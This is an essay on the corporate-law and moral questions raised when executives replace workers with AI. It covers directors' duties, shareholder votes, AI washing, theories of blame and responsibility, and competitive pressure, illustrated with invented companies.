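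Companies can also protect their leaders from paying for carelessness. In June 2026 Walmart (2026) reported that holders of about 77 percent of its shares had voted for a clause limiting certain officers' personal liability, as Delaware law allows. Such a clause cannot protect officers who act in bad faith or officers whom shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

Some companies are moving their registration to states where suing is even harder. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) found that Texas was the most popular destination for companies changing their state of registration, and that Exxon Mobil and Dell had won approval to move there. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its shares, or $3 billion worth at a $100 billion company, before bringing a derivative action.

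### The duty of oversight

Directors can also harm a company by failing to notice or stop wrongdoing. Caremark, the company in Allen's case, had to pay about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders said the directors should have prevented this. Allen held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information, including whether the company is obeying the law. But he called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and thought this one was very weak.

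A claimant can now win such a case by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or that they knew of a warning sign (a "red flag") and deliberately ignored it. Either way, the claimant has to prove bad faith. Courts have become more willing to let these claims go ahead, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, but the standard remains high.

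In January 2023, the Delaware judge in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, who run a company from day to day. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and committing it himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors had this duty. The judge ruled that officers must also watch for red flags, usually within their own area, and deal with them or report them to their superiors.

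The claimants gained less from the ruling than its fame suggests. In March, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem by hiring consultants, changing policies and improving training. The directors did not have to show that these measures had worked. The case against Fairhurst then failed because the shareholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue him, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains.

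The McDonald's case still matters to workers. Several of the claimants were a Teamsters union branch's benefit funds, which could sue because they owned shares. Laster also wrote that directors and officers "must take care of the corporation's workers", though his reason was that workers create long-term value for shareholders.

The duty of oversight could therefore apply if Tolland's head of human resources knew that its software was illegally selecting older staff for dismissal and did nothing. It could also apply if she knew that the company was ignoring the law on layoff notices. But it would not help anyone challenge a lawful decision to automate that the board had discussed and approved.

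### Employees' interests in British law

In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders and, in doing so, to "have regard to" several other matters, including employees' interests. A director who replaced staff with AI without considering their interests would breach this duty.

Directors can consider employees' interests and then decide against them. Employees cannot enforce section 172, and a shareholder needs a court's permission to bring a derivative claim. In 2023 the High Court refused permission to ClientEarth, an environmental group that owned a few Shell shares and wanted to challenge the directors' climate strategy. The judge left it to the directors to weigh competing considerations. A court would probably treat a decision to replace staff with AI the same way.

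### Employee seats on German boards

Large German companies have two boards. A management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the management board's members, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, and a third in companies with between 500 and 2,000.

These representatives help choose the managers, whereas a works council bargains with management over a particular change. But the representatives cannot outvote the shareholders' side. If a board with 20 seats splits ten to ten, the chair has a second vote, and the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair.

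Volkswagen's employees had strong influence on its supervisory board, but they affected the method of its planned job cuts more than the number. They held half the seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, which often sides with them, held two of the others. In December 2024, after strikes, the company agreed with its union to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 without compulsory layoffs.

Employee seats on boards do not seem to discourage investment in machines. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform. The older companies had to give employees a third of board seats, but most of the newer ones did not. Companies with employee seats used more capital per worker, outsourced less and did not pay higher wages. This is evidence against the view that workers on boards would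 block new technology, though most of the companies were small and the study predates generative AI.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose stated in its founding document. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

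Workers who lose their jobs to an Anthropic model could well count as people affected by its conduct. Anthropic's directors could therefore delay a product or restrict its use to protect jobs, and shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. But the workers could not sue if the directors did nothing. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

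Anthropic also has a trust that can choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The trust protects the public purpose better than the legal form does, because it can replace directors who neglect that purpose. Displaced workers have no say in who sits on the trust.

### How much protection is law and how much is proposal?

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses these questions most directly, examining companies that adopt AI. It compares directors' duties in several countries with British legal roots and concludes that most let directors consider employees, but none clearly puts employees first. India comes closest because its law lists employees alongside shareholders without ranking them.

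Existing company law is discouraging for workers. A British board is probably safe if its minutes show that it considered employees' interests even briefly. South Africa is unusual in allowing trade unions to bring derivative actions, but a union there would still have to show that the directors had failed the company.

The paper then argues that directors should do more than the law demands by consulting staff early, retraining them where possible and treating those who leave with dignity. It proposes that society's expectations should help define what acting in a company's "best interests" means. Its closest support is a 2008 Canadian Supreme Court decision, *BCE*, under which directors should treat stakeholders fairly but may decide whose interests prevail. No court cited in the paper has required a board to retrain workers before replacing them with AI.

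Its main argument for going further is that companies that treat workers badly will damage their reputations. Its two examples are Commonwealth Bank's failed voice-bot plan and a remark by Accenture's chief executive that staff who could not learn new skills would be "exiting" quickly.

But the bank backed down after a union challenge, and *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* does not show that the remark harmed Accenture. Block's shares rose when it cut 4,000 jobs. If a board expects investors to welcome job cuts, this argument gives it little reason to treat workers better, so it needs a moral one.

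### How shareholders vote on AI and jobs

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In most proposals, they ask for a report or a policy, and the board can usually ignore the result even if a majority votes in favour.

In 2026 United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail workers, proposed that Walmart report on how AI was affecting its workforce and explain the principles it uses to measure and address those effects (PRI, *Workforce Implications of Adoption of AI & Automation at Walmart, Inc*). Ava Williams, who works nights at a Walmart in Spokane, told the shareholder meeting that AI-driven standards were causing injuries and burnout (Carrier Management, 2026). The proposal received just under 5 percent of the vote.

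The table compares that result with votes on related subjects, using figures from Walmart (2025) and *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

| Company and year | Subject of the proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 2025 | Health and safety governance | 7.0% |
| Walmart, 2026 | Health and safety governance | 6.63% |
| Walmart, 2026 | Effects of AI and automation on the workplace | 4.95% |
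| Amazon, 2026 | An AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Effects of AI and data centres on climate targets | 18.4% |

The founding Walton family owns roughly 45 percent of Walmart. If the family voted against the AI proposal, only about a tenth of the other votes were in favour. Amazon's 0.001 percent is harder to interpret, because even the least popular proposals at Walmart in 2025 received about 0.4 percent. Something unusual about the Amazon vote may explain the figure.

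Average support for AI proposals in general also fell at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The proposals covered different subjects each year, so the decline does not prove that investors changed their minds. For comparison, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) put average support for all shareholder proposals at 24 percent in the first half of 2026.

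Founders who hold most of the votes can defeat a proposal that most other shareholders want. The founders control 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 percent at Alphabet, while owning less than a fifth of each company's economic value. In 2026 most of the other shareholders voted to give every share one vote, but they were outvoted.

Companies can also keep some proposals off the ballot. The US securities regulator, the SEC, used to review most of these exclusions, but largely stopped in November 2025. Amazon then excluded seven proposals, including one on responsible AI and one on the right to unionise. SOC Investment Group organised a protest vote against the directors it held responsible, but Westcott found that such campaigns had little effect.

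### Do job cuts raise executives' pay?

Job cuts can raise executives' bonuses and the value of their shares, as at Block.

Older studies disagree about whether chief executives generally earn more after layoffs. In *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance* (1998), Kevin Hallock found that US companies that announced layoffs paid their chief executives more and gave them larger raises. But those companies tended to be bigger, and the difference disappeared once he accounted for size and other factors. In a 2007 study, Jeffrey Brookman, Saeyoung Chang and Craig Rennie found that chief executives who announced layoffs received about 23 percent more the next year than comparable ones who did not, almost entirely in shares and options. Boards may have granted these to reward the layoffs, or to encourage the executives to rebuild their companies afterwards.

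Shareholders of US listed companies also cast advisory votes on executive pay. Support averaged 91.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Westcott, so most boards are under little pressure to cut executives' pay after a layoff.

One US disclosure rule can make automation look fair. Listed companies must publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. If a chief executive earns $10 million and the median employee $50,000, the ratio is 200 to 1. If the company automates its worst-paid jobs and the median rises to $65,000, the ratio falls to about 154 to 1, although nobody has received a raise. To discourage careless job cuts, a board could hold back part of an executive's bonus until the company has shown that the software works.

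### When investors can sue over false claims about AI

Investors have a better chance of winning a suit against an executive who lies about AI than against one who uses it to replace people. Under the main US rule on securities fraud, they have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money because they relied on it when buying or selling shares.

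Suppose Tolland says that AI has taken over the work of all 1,000 people it dismissed, and its shares rise from $50 to $60. Internal records later show that the true number is 200, and the shares fall to $52. Someone who bought at $60 might have a claim for the loss. The dismissed workers would not, nor would a shareholder who had not bought or sold.

Tolland would face much less legal risk if it had only predicted that AI would do the work, because US law protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings. Companies can often stay silent, too. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company breaks the main fraud rule by leaving something out only if the omission makes another statement misleading. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any risk from AI.

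Lawyers also use "AI washing" to mean exaggerating what a company's AI can do, and most of the cases in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* are of that kind. US authorities accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising about $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand. Shareholders of the advertising company AppLovin sued over its claims about an AI upgrade. A false explanation for layoffs would be harder to challenge than these claims about products, because investors would have to show that they would have valued the company differently had they known that the real reason was over-hiring.

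### Did the Business Roundtable's promise change anything?

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large US companies. They promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, and to help employees learn new skills for a changing world. The Roundtable had previously said that companies existed mainly to serve shareholders.

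The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubted that the signatories intended to change much. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they asked companies whether their boards had approved the decision to sign, and 47 of the 48 that replied said no. A chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company worked would normally have consulted the board.

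*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined the governance documents of more than 100 companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Companies that had updated their guidelines since signing generally had not raised the status of groups other than shareholders, and most guidelines still put shareholders first. Directors' pay also remained tied to shareholder value. When shareholders asked companies to carry out the statement, the companies typically replied that they did not need to change anything.

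This is good evidence that signing did not change whom directors formally serve. It is weaker evidence of how companies treated workers, since a company could offer better training without rewriting its guidelines. Defenders could also say that the signatories already treated employees well and were describing their existing practice.

*Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2023) examined more than 100 large company sales agreed during the pandemic, when executives could have bargained with buyers to protect jobs. The executives generally secured large gains for shareholders, and often for themselves, but little protection for workers. Selling a company is different from automating it, but in both cases executives can give up some of the financial gain in return for better treatment of staff.

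Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, signed the statement. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a partisan report from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, contrasts the company's $59.2 billion profit the previous year with the 27,000 people it had laid off since 2022. The contrast does not show that Amazon broke its promise, because the statement did not specify how many jobs a profitable company should keep or how much retraining it owed the people it laid off.

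## Are executives morally responsible for the harm their AI job cuts do?

A chief executive can obey company law, which mostly protects shareholders, and still deserve blame for the harm her AI job cuts do to workers. Moral philosophers commonly look for four conditions before they blame someone: she had control over what happened, she knew what would follow or was at fault for not knowing, she had a reasonable alternative, and she lacked an adequate justification. If any of the first three is missing, she has an excuse, and it is unfair to blame her even if the act was wrong. An adequate justification means that she did nothing wrong.

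Consider the chief executives of three invented companies that deploy AI:

- Brackley sells software, employs 2,000 people and made a profit of $300 million last year. Its chief executive tries out a new AI model for a month and then dismisses 1,000 people.
- Penhale is a translation agency with 200 staff. Its customers are switching to cheap machine translation, and it will run out of money in six months. Its chief executive has AI write the first drafts and dismisses 120 people.
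- Sturt is a profitable accounting firm that normally hires 100 graduates a year. Its chief executive gives their work to AI and hires none. Nobody loses a job.

### Applying the conditions of blame

All three chief executives had some control, since the dismissals and the hiring freeze would not have happened without their decisions. But that only makes each of them one cause among several. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that identifying one person as an important cause requires a further judgement, often that the person failed to do what we were entitled to expect. At Penhale, the customers who left are also a cause. If its chief executive had done nothing, all 200 people would have lost their jobs six months later, possibly without severance. Compared with doing nothing, his decision costs 120 people up to six months' pay and, if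 the plan works, saves 80 jobs.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that an executive who did not foresee the exact mistake is still not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. In a month with a new model, Brackley's chief executive would learn little about the unusual cases that take up much of her staff's time, so she would be negligent if she did not ask the people who handle them.

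Sturt's chief executive has a better claim to ignorance. Graduates can apply elsewhere if one firm stops hiring them, but many will have nowhere to go if fifty firms stop in the same year. She may not know what the other forty-nine are planning.

Executives who say they had no choice rarely mean it literally. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but we have to judge him by the options he had. Barry and Macdonald use a similar test in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, which is about shoppers and sweatshops. They would hold a person liable for harm that person could reasonably have foreseen and could have avoided without great sacrifice.

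Brackley's obvious alternative was to stop replacing staff who leave. If 15 percent leave each year, it will have 1,445 people after two years and will need to dismiss 445 instead of 1,000. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, going slower means giving up about $140 million of savings over the two years, ignoring severance. Brackley could afford that, but it comes to about $256,000 for each of the 555 people it avoids dismissing. Its chief executive could reasonably reply that she would do more good by dismissing them now and paying them generously, provided she actually does pay them generously.

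Penhale's chief executive could have considered shorter hours, lower pay or a sale of the business. If none of these would have saved the company, he is not to blame for the cuts. But he would be partly to blame if he had ignored falling orders for three years and so left himself with no better options.

Penhale's cuts also have a strong justification, because they save 80 jobs. Brackley's chief executive has to rely on a more general argument. Societies have become richer largely because companies learned to produce more with fewer people, and a rule against cutting jobs at profitable companies would slow that down. Critics can answer that her shareholders each gain a little while each dismissed worker loses a lot. Her argument also works only if the software can do the job, because society gains nothing if the work goes undone. It therefore cannot justify dismissing people on an untested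 forecast, though pressure from rivals might strengthen her case if it left her no time for a test.

She therefore deserves blame if she cut jobs without finding out whether the software worked, or without considering gentler options. Brackley's profits make it much harder for her to claim that she had to act at once, though they do not make her blameworthy by themselves.

Sturt's chief executive owes no particular graduate a job, so it is hard to blame her for any one person's disappointment. But she can be criticised if she plans to hire experienced accountants later from firms that still train beginners, because Sturt would then benefit from training that its competitors paid for.

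### The problem of many hands

In a company, the chief executive might set the target for job cuts, an IT manager might vouch for the software, and division heads might choose whom to lay off. This is the problem of many hands, which Thompson set out in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* and Bovens also discusses.

Thompson thinks both usual solutions are unfair. If we blame only individuals, we may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" and suffer nothing. If we blame only the organisation, we treat all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that when a leader takes responsibility, people often stop looking for anyone else at fault.

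But Thompson also thinks we can blame individuals much more than people assume. Suppose a division head at Brackley says that somebody else would have drawn up the list of names if he had refused. Thompson rejects this excuse because the replacement could say the same, and so could the next one, until nobody was responsible. He counts the division head's action as a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to do the same thing.

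Describing the harm precisely also makes it easier to assign responsibility. Thompson notes that it may be impossible to name the person who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to name whoever skipped the usual safety checks. Likewise, nobody at Brackley is responsible for AI's overall effect on employment, but somebody decided not to test the software on real work.

When several people's actions combine to produce an outcome, it may be that none of them is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void. Responsibility can also be fragmented, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for most AI layoffs seems fragmented. The chief executive is responsible for the size of the cut, the IT manager for any exaggeration about the software, and the division heads for any unfairness in choosing whom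 to lay off.

Thompson accepts that some harm may remain unaccounted for even after each person is blamed for their part. He proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design, so that it is clear who should have prevented the next failure. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because people often learn how an organisation works by befriending those who run it. At Brackley, the board could appoint a director to check whether the software works before any further dismissals. She would need access to the teams that use it, and her bonus should not depend on the savings.

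Investigators still have to find out who made which mistakes. The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals, and Thompson complains that its report used phrases such as "information was not shared". Readers could not tell who had failed to share it, or whose job needed to change. A board has the same difficulty when its company announces that an automation project "did not meet expectations".

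### Can a company itself be to blame?

People often blame Block or Amazon as well as the executives who run them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a long dispute over whether only individual human beings can be morally responsible or whether groups such as companies can be too.

Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, an organisation chart and rules that determine whose decisions count as the company's and which reasons it acts on. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit gives three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must face a significant choice, be able to judge the value of the options, and be able to act on that judgement. He thinks companies routinely meet all three, and that a company can be fully responsible even when its members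 have excuses.

Pettit has long used voting puzzles to show how a group's decision can differ from its members' views. Suppose a board of three will replace a department with AI only if the software is reliable, it saves money and the staff cannot move to other work. The directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Is the software reliable? | Does it save money? | Is there no other work for the staff? | Should the company cut the jobs? |
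|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the board's rule |

The board cuts the jobs even though every director thinks it should not. Each director can truthfully say they opposed the cuts, yet the company decided to make them.

Critics reply that a company has no mind. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that people are responsible for acts they carry out with their own bodies and from their own intentions, and that a company has neither a body nor intentions. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that corporate social responsibility is weak because people mistakenly treat companies as moral agents, and suggests pursuing it as a political goal instead.

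This dispute has limited bearing on AI job cuts. Thompson observes that we can fine or condemn a company whether or not it is a moral agent, and that its members will feel the effects. Decisions like the one in the table are also probably rare. Dorsey wrote that the decision at Block was his, so we can identify someone to question without a theory of corporate minds. Even in the table's example, whoever chose the voting rule could have asked the directors for a final vote on the whole plan.

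Blaming the company clears its managers only if some of the company's blame belongs to no individual, even in principle, and Garrett (1989) questioned whether that ever happens. Some people hope to clear managers this way, and Garrett described the political appeal of the idea, which would let liberals direct their outrage at the corporation while conservatives defended the innocence of the people in it.

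Even if it does happen, executives can still be to blame alongside the company. Barry and Macdonald imagine ten people pushing a rock down a hill onto a car when five could have done it. No one person's push was necessary, but all ten can be liable for the damage. Finding one of them liable does not excuse the others. Brackley can be at fault for having no procedure for testing software, and its chief executive can also be at fault for going ahead without a test.

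### Responsibility without blame

The case of Sturt is harder, because graduates can suffer badly even if no firm has done anything wrong. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, developed a theory for such cases while writing about the factories that make cheap clothes. Her *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) describes structural injustice as a wrong that arises when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules. Together, their actions put a large group under threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop their abilities, while others benefit.

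Not all displacement by AI is an injustice. A clerk who loses a job to AI and finds a similar one within a month has probably suffered only a setback. A generation of graduates who cannot get the first job that would teach them a profession comes much closer to suffering an injustice.

Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under the liability model, we look for the person who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly, and then blame them or make them pay. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. She sets out five differences:

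- Finding one party responsible does not clear the others.
- Normal practice may itself be what is wrong.
- The aim is mainly to prevent future harm, not to settle accounts for the past.
- Each person bears part of the responsibility, although nobody can measure the parts.
- People can meet it only by acting together.

Responsibility is shared but not equal. A summary of one of Young's talks by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, lists four considerations that help people decide where to put their effort: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Sturt's chief executive has power over 100 places a year. She is privileged because her firm profits from the lower payroll. Young uses "interest" mainly for victims, who share responsibility because they have the most to gain from change. Sturt has an interest too, because it will need experienced accountants in ten years.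 It also has the collective ability to act through its professional body.

She could therefore propose that accounting firms jointly pay for training places, or support a levy on firms that train nobody. Competition law limits what rivals can agree about hiring and pay, so she may have to lobby for a public scheme. In *Responsibility & Global Labor Justice* (2004), Young says people with such responsibilities have a lot of discretion about how to meet them but must aim at a result. A speech about the future of work would not be enough if graduates still had nowhere to train.

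One worry about Young's theory is that executives will welcome it because it gives them responsibility without blame. Young wants to keep the liability model for people who break the law or mistreat workers, and thinks factory bosses who do so deserve punishment. But she also says executives at distant retailers are right to be indignant when campaigners blame them for factory conditions, and that blame makes people defensive when they need to cooperate.

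Barry and Macdonald doubt both points. They argue that Young defines liability too narrowly by counting people as liable only if the harm would have been smaller or absent without their actions. Blaming companies such as Nike also seems to have helped the campaign against sweatshops by giving ordinary shoppers a reason to get involved.

Their criticism is especially strong for a company that replaces its own staff. Brackley's chief executive decided to dismiss 1,000 of her own company's employees, whereas a retailer may be several contractors away from the factory that makes its shirts. We should first ask whether she is to blame under the ordinary conditions. If she is, taking part in an industry training scheme doesn't make up for it.

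The model may also pick out the wrong people. Gunnemyr argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020) that Young assigns responsibility to everyone who takes part in an unjust process and to nobody else. Gunnemyr objects that a bystander can have a duty to save a drowning child he did nothing to endanger. By the same reasoning, a rich company that has never cut a job might have a responsibility to help graduates simply because it can. Gunnemyr also thinks that participants can have excuses or more important obligations. Penhale has six months of money left, so its chief executive could reasonably put his remaining staff first.

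### Harming and wronging

An executive can harm workers, leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, without wronging them. Wronging people means violating a claim they have against you. If a better bakery opens across the street, it may ruin the old one, but the old baker had no claim to keep her customers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose a contest, such as an examination or competition for places in a crowded profession, have no right to be spared the loss unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

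The companies that sell machine translation and the customers who switched to it have both harmed Penhale's translators in this way, but neither group wronged the translators by competing fairly or choosing a cheaper product.

An employer has a closer relationship with its staff, so it has more ways to wrong them. It may have promised them job security, or persuaded them to move house or learn skills that are useful nowhere else. If Brackley told its engineers in January that their jobs were safe and dismissed them in March, it may have wronged them even if the software works perfectly. It would also wrong them if it chose whom to dismiss because of personal grudges.

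People can also suffer a wrong without much harm. Suppose Brackley tells an engineer that AI has taken over her work when the company had simply hired too many people, and she finds a better job the following week. She is no worse off, but the company still lied to her about why it dismissed her. AI washing can therefore wrong workers even when the job cuts are justified.

### What a justified cut leaves behind

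An executive who was right to cut jobs and wronged nobody may still owe the workers something. The least demanding duty is to explain the decision. People who lose their income through someone else's decision have good reason to want to know why, and a truthful answer requires little of the company. It should cover what the software now does and which alternatives the company rejected. Sturt cannot write to graduates who never applied, but it can tell universities that it has stopped hiring so that students can plan.

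Regret is also appropriate when nobody is at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort him, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Penhale's chief executive is in a similar position, except that he acted deliberately. He can believe that he made the right choice and still feel that he himself did this to 120 people. An executive who boasts to investors about how few people she now needs shows no sign of such regret. Her boasting does not make a justified cut wrong, but it gives the workers a separate reason to resent her.

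A duty to repair is more controversial. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay $500 because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If Brackley saves $100 million a year by dismissing half its staff, one could similarly argue that it should bear some of the dismissed workers' losses.

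The comparison is imperfect because workers do not own their jobs the way the dock owner owned the dock. It is most convincing when workers had some other claim on the company, for example if they gave up other careers because of its assurances. Without such a claim, the case for repair has to rest on fairness, since the company keeps the gains from a change that costs its former staff their income. Brackley can easily afford to share those gains, but Penhale may have little to offer its translators beyond an honest explanation and a good reference.

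## Does competition excuse executives who replace workers with AI?

An executive who replaces workers with AI can argue that competition forced her to. Suppose two insurers charge the same prices, and one replaces its claims staff with software and cuts its prices. The other starts losing customers. If its chief executive refuses to automate, the company shrinks and perhaps fails, and the staff she was protecting lose their jobs along with everyone else. She also can't wait for proof that the software works, because a company that falls a year behind may never catch up.

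An executive who cites competition as an excuse is making three claims: that she had no choice, because refusing would have ruined the company; that her decision made no difference, because the workers would have lost their jobs anyway; and that she treated nobody unfairly, because she only did what her competitors were free to do. She needs an excuse only if the job cuts would otherwise be wrong, for example because she dismissed people on the basis of an untested forecast.

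### Would the company have failed?

Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, base their version of the excuse on Thomas Hobbes's argument that morality cannot require people to make themselves easy prey. They accept it only if the company has no assurance that others will follow the rules and must break them to protect its vital interests. The excuse fails if a reasonable management team could have seen a less harmful way to avoid a serious competitive disadvantage.

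They also think managers can rarely use this excuse for themselves. A chief executive whose company fails still has legal protection and, in many countries, a welfare state. The company might have an excuse, but only if its survival matters morally in its own right, which few philosophers accept.

In the 1983 essay *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, Kavka argues that a company's survival matters only if its failure would seriously damage the lives of its owners or employees. That fits Penhale, the invented translation agency with six months of money left, where the reason to save the company is the 80 jobs that would remain. But Kavka adds that a company cannot claim self-defence if it is too large or dominant for its rivals to threaten.

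Brackley, the invented software company, makes $300 million a year and could save $100 million by dismissing half its staff. Suppose a rival of the same size makes that cut and passes the whole saving on to customers. If Brackley matches the new prices without dismissing anyone, it still makes about $200 million. It may have to automate eventually, but it has time to test the software and let some people leave on their own.

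Real companies often have room like this. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that within a typical narrow US manufacturing industry, plants near the top produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom, yet the less efficient plants were still in business. That evidence is old, and inefficient software companies may find it harder to survive. But most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed last winter said AI had not yet affected their companies' productivity, so few companies can then have faced a rival whose costs AI had cut sharply.

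Executives can also misjudge what competition requires. Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, on its lending before the 2008 crash. He said that if the bank had stopped, its competitors would have taken its customers "with glee". But he conceded that stopping would have hurt the bank less than the crash did.

### Would the workers have lost their jobs anyway?

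The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons but takes a job doing so, knowing that someone else would otherwise take it. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that taking the job isn't wrong if it really changes nothing. But he thinks people who make this argument often overlook some of the consequences.

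The reply is weaker for an AI layoff. Another scientist can do what the first one refused to do, but no competitor can dismiss Brackley's staff. It can only try to win Brackley's customers, which may take years or fail. Even if Brackley would have had to dismiss an engineer in two years, dismissing her now costs her up to two years' pay.

A chief executive might say that the board would replace her with someone who would make the same cuts. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should take into account whether a person makes a difference. On that view, she could have a good reason to stay if she can win slower cuts or better severance than a successor would. The argument does not excuse her if she stays and makes the cuts as carelessly as a successor would.

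Sturt, the accounting firm that stopped hiring graduates, could argue that its 100 graduate places make up a tiny part of the labour market. Glover answers this kind of argument with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's plate and tells himself that nobody will notice one bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility. By the same reasoning, if fifty firms together leave a generation of graduates without training, Sturt is responsible for its share.

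Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's action makes others more likely to do the same, as when people sell a falling currency. Job cuts could spread this way. An executive who promotes job cuts as a model for other businesses, as Dorsey has, cannot say that the cuts influence nobody. Kavka thinks leaders and trend-setters in business have a special duty to keep to ethical standards, because others are more likely to imitate them.

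*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an experimental study, found that people did not use this excuse when a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise take the opportunity. This suggests that what executives come to regard as normal in AI layoffs could affect how many of them rely on the excuse.

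Glover is equally sceptical of people who refuse to take part in something mainly to stay morally pure. If Penhale's chief executive refused on principle to use AI, all 200 of his staff would suffer the consequences.

### Did the executive treat anyone unfairly?

Companies can take each other's customers without treating each other unfairly. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that competition permits more self-interested behaviour towards outsiders, but that dealings inside a company call for "much greater exercise of moral restraint", because the checks that competition provides are missing there. Employees are insiders, so competition is a poor defence for an executive who mistreats them. Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that competition needs no separate morality because ordinary morality can already accommodate it. On either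 view, Brackley's freedom to compete hard for customers does not settle how it may treat its engineers.

Kavka also considers who is harmed. Breaking a moral rule in self-defence is easier to justify when the harm falls on rivals who broke it first. If Brackley copies a rival that dismisses people carelessly, most of the harm falls on Brackley's own staff, who broke no rule.

Executives have two good points about fairness. Silver and Garofalo suggest that the public may lack the standing to blame companies for giving in to competition, since society designed markets to be competitive and enjoys the low prices. That is a reasonable reply to a customer who always buys the cheapest insurance, but less so to a dismissed claims handler who had no say in the matter. It can also be unfair to expect one company to bear a cost that all its rivals avoid, especially if each company gains by doing something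 that hurts them all.

### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model such a situation in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces them with AI keeps the savings but shares the lost sales with the other companies in its industry.

In the basic model, identical companies in one industry all decide at the same time, and only once, how many jobs to automate. Wages are fixed, and AI produces as much as the workers it replaces. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, owners buy none of them, and every company gets an equal share of sales.

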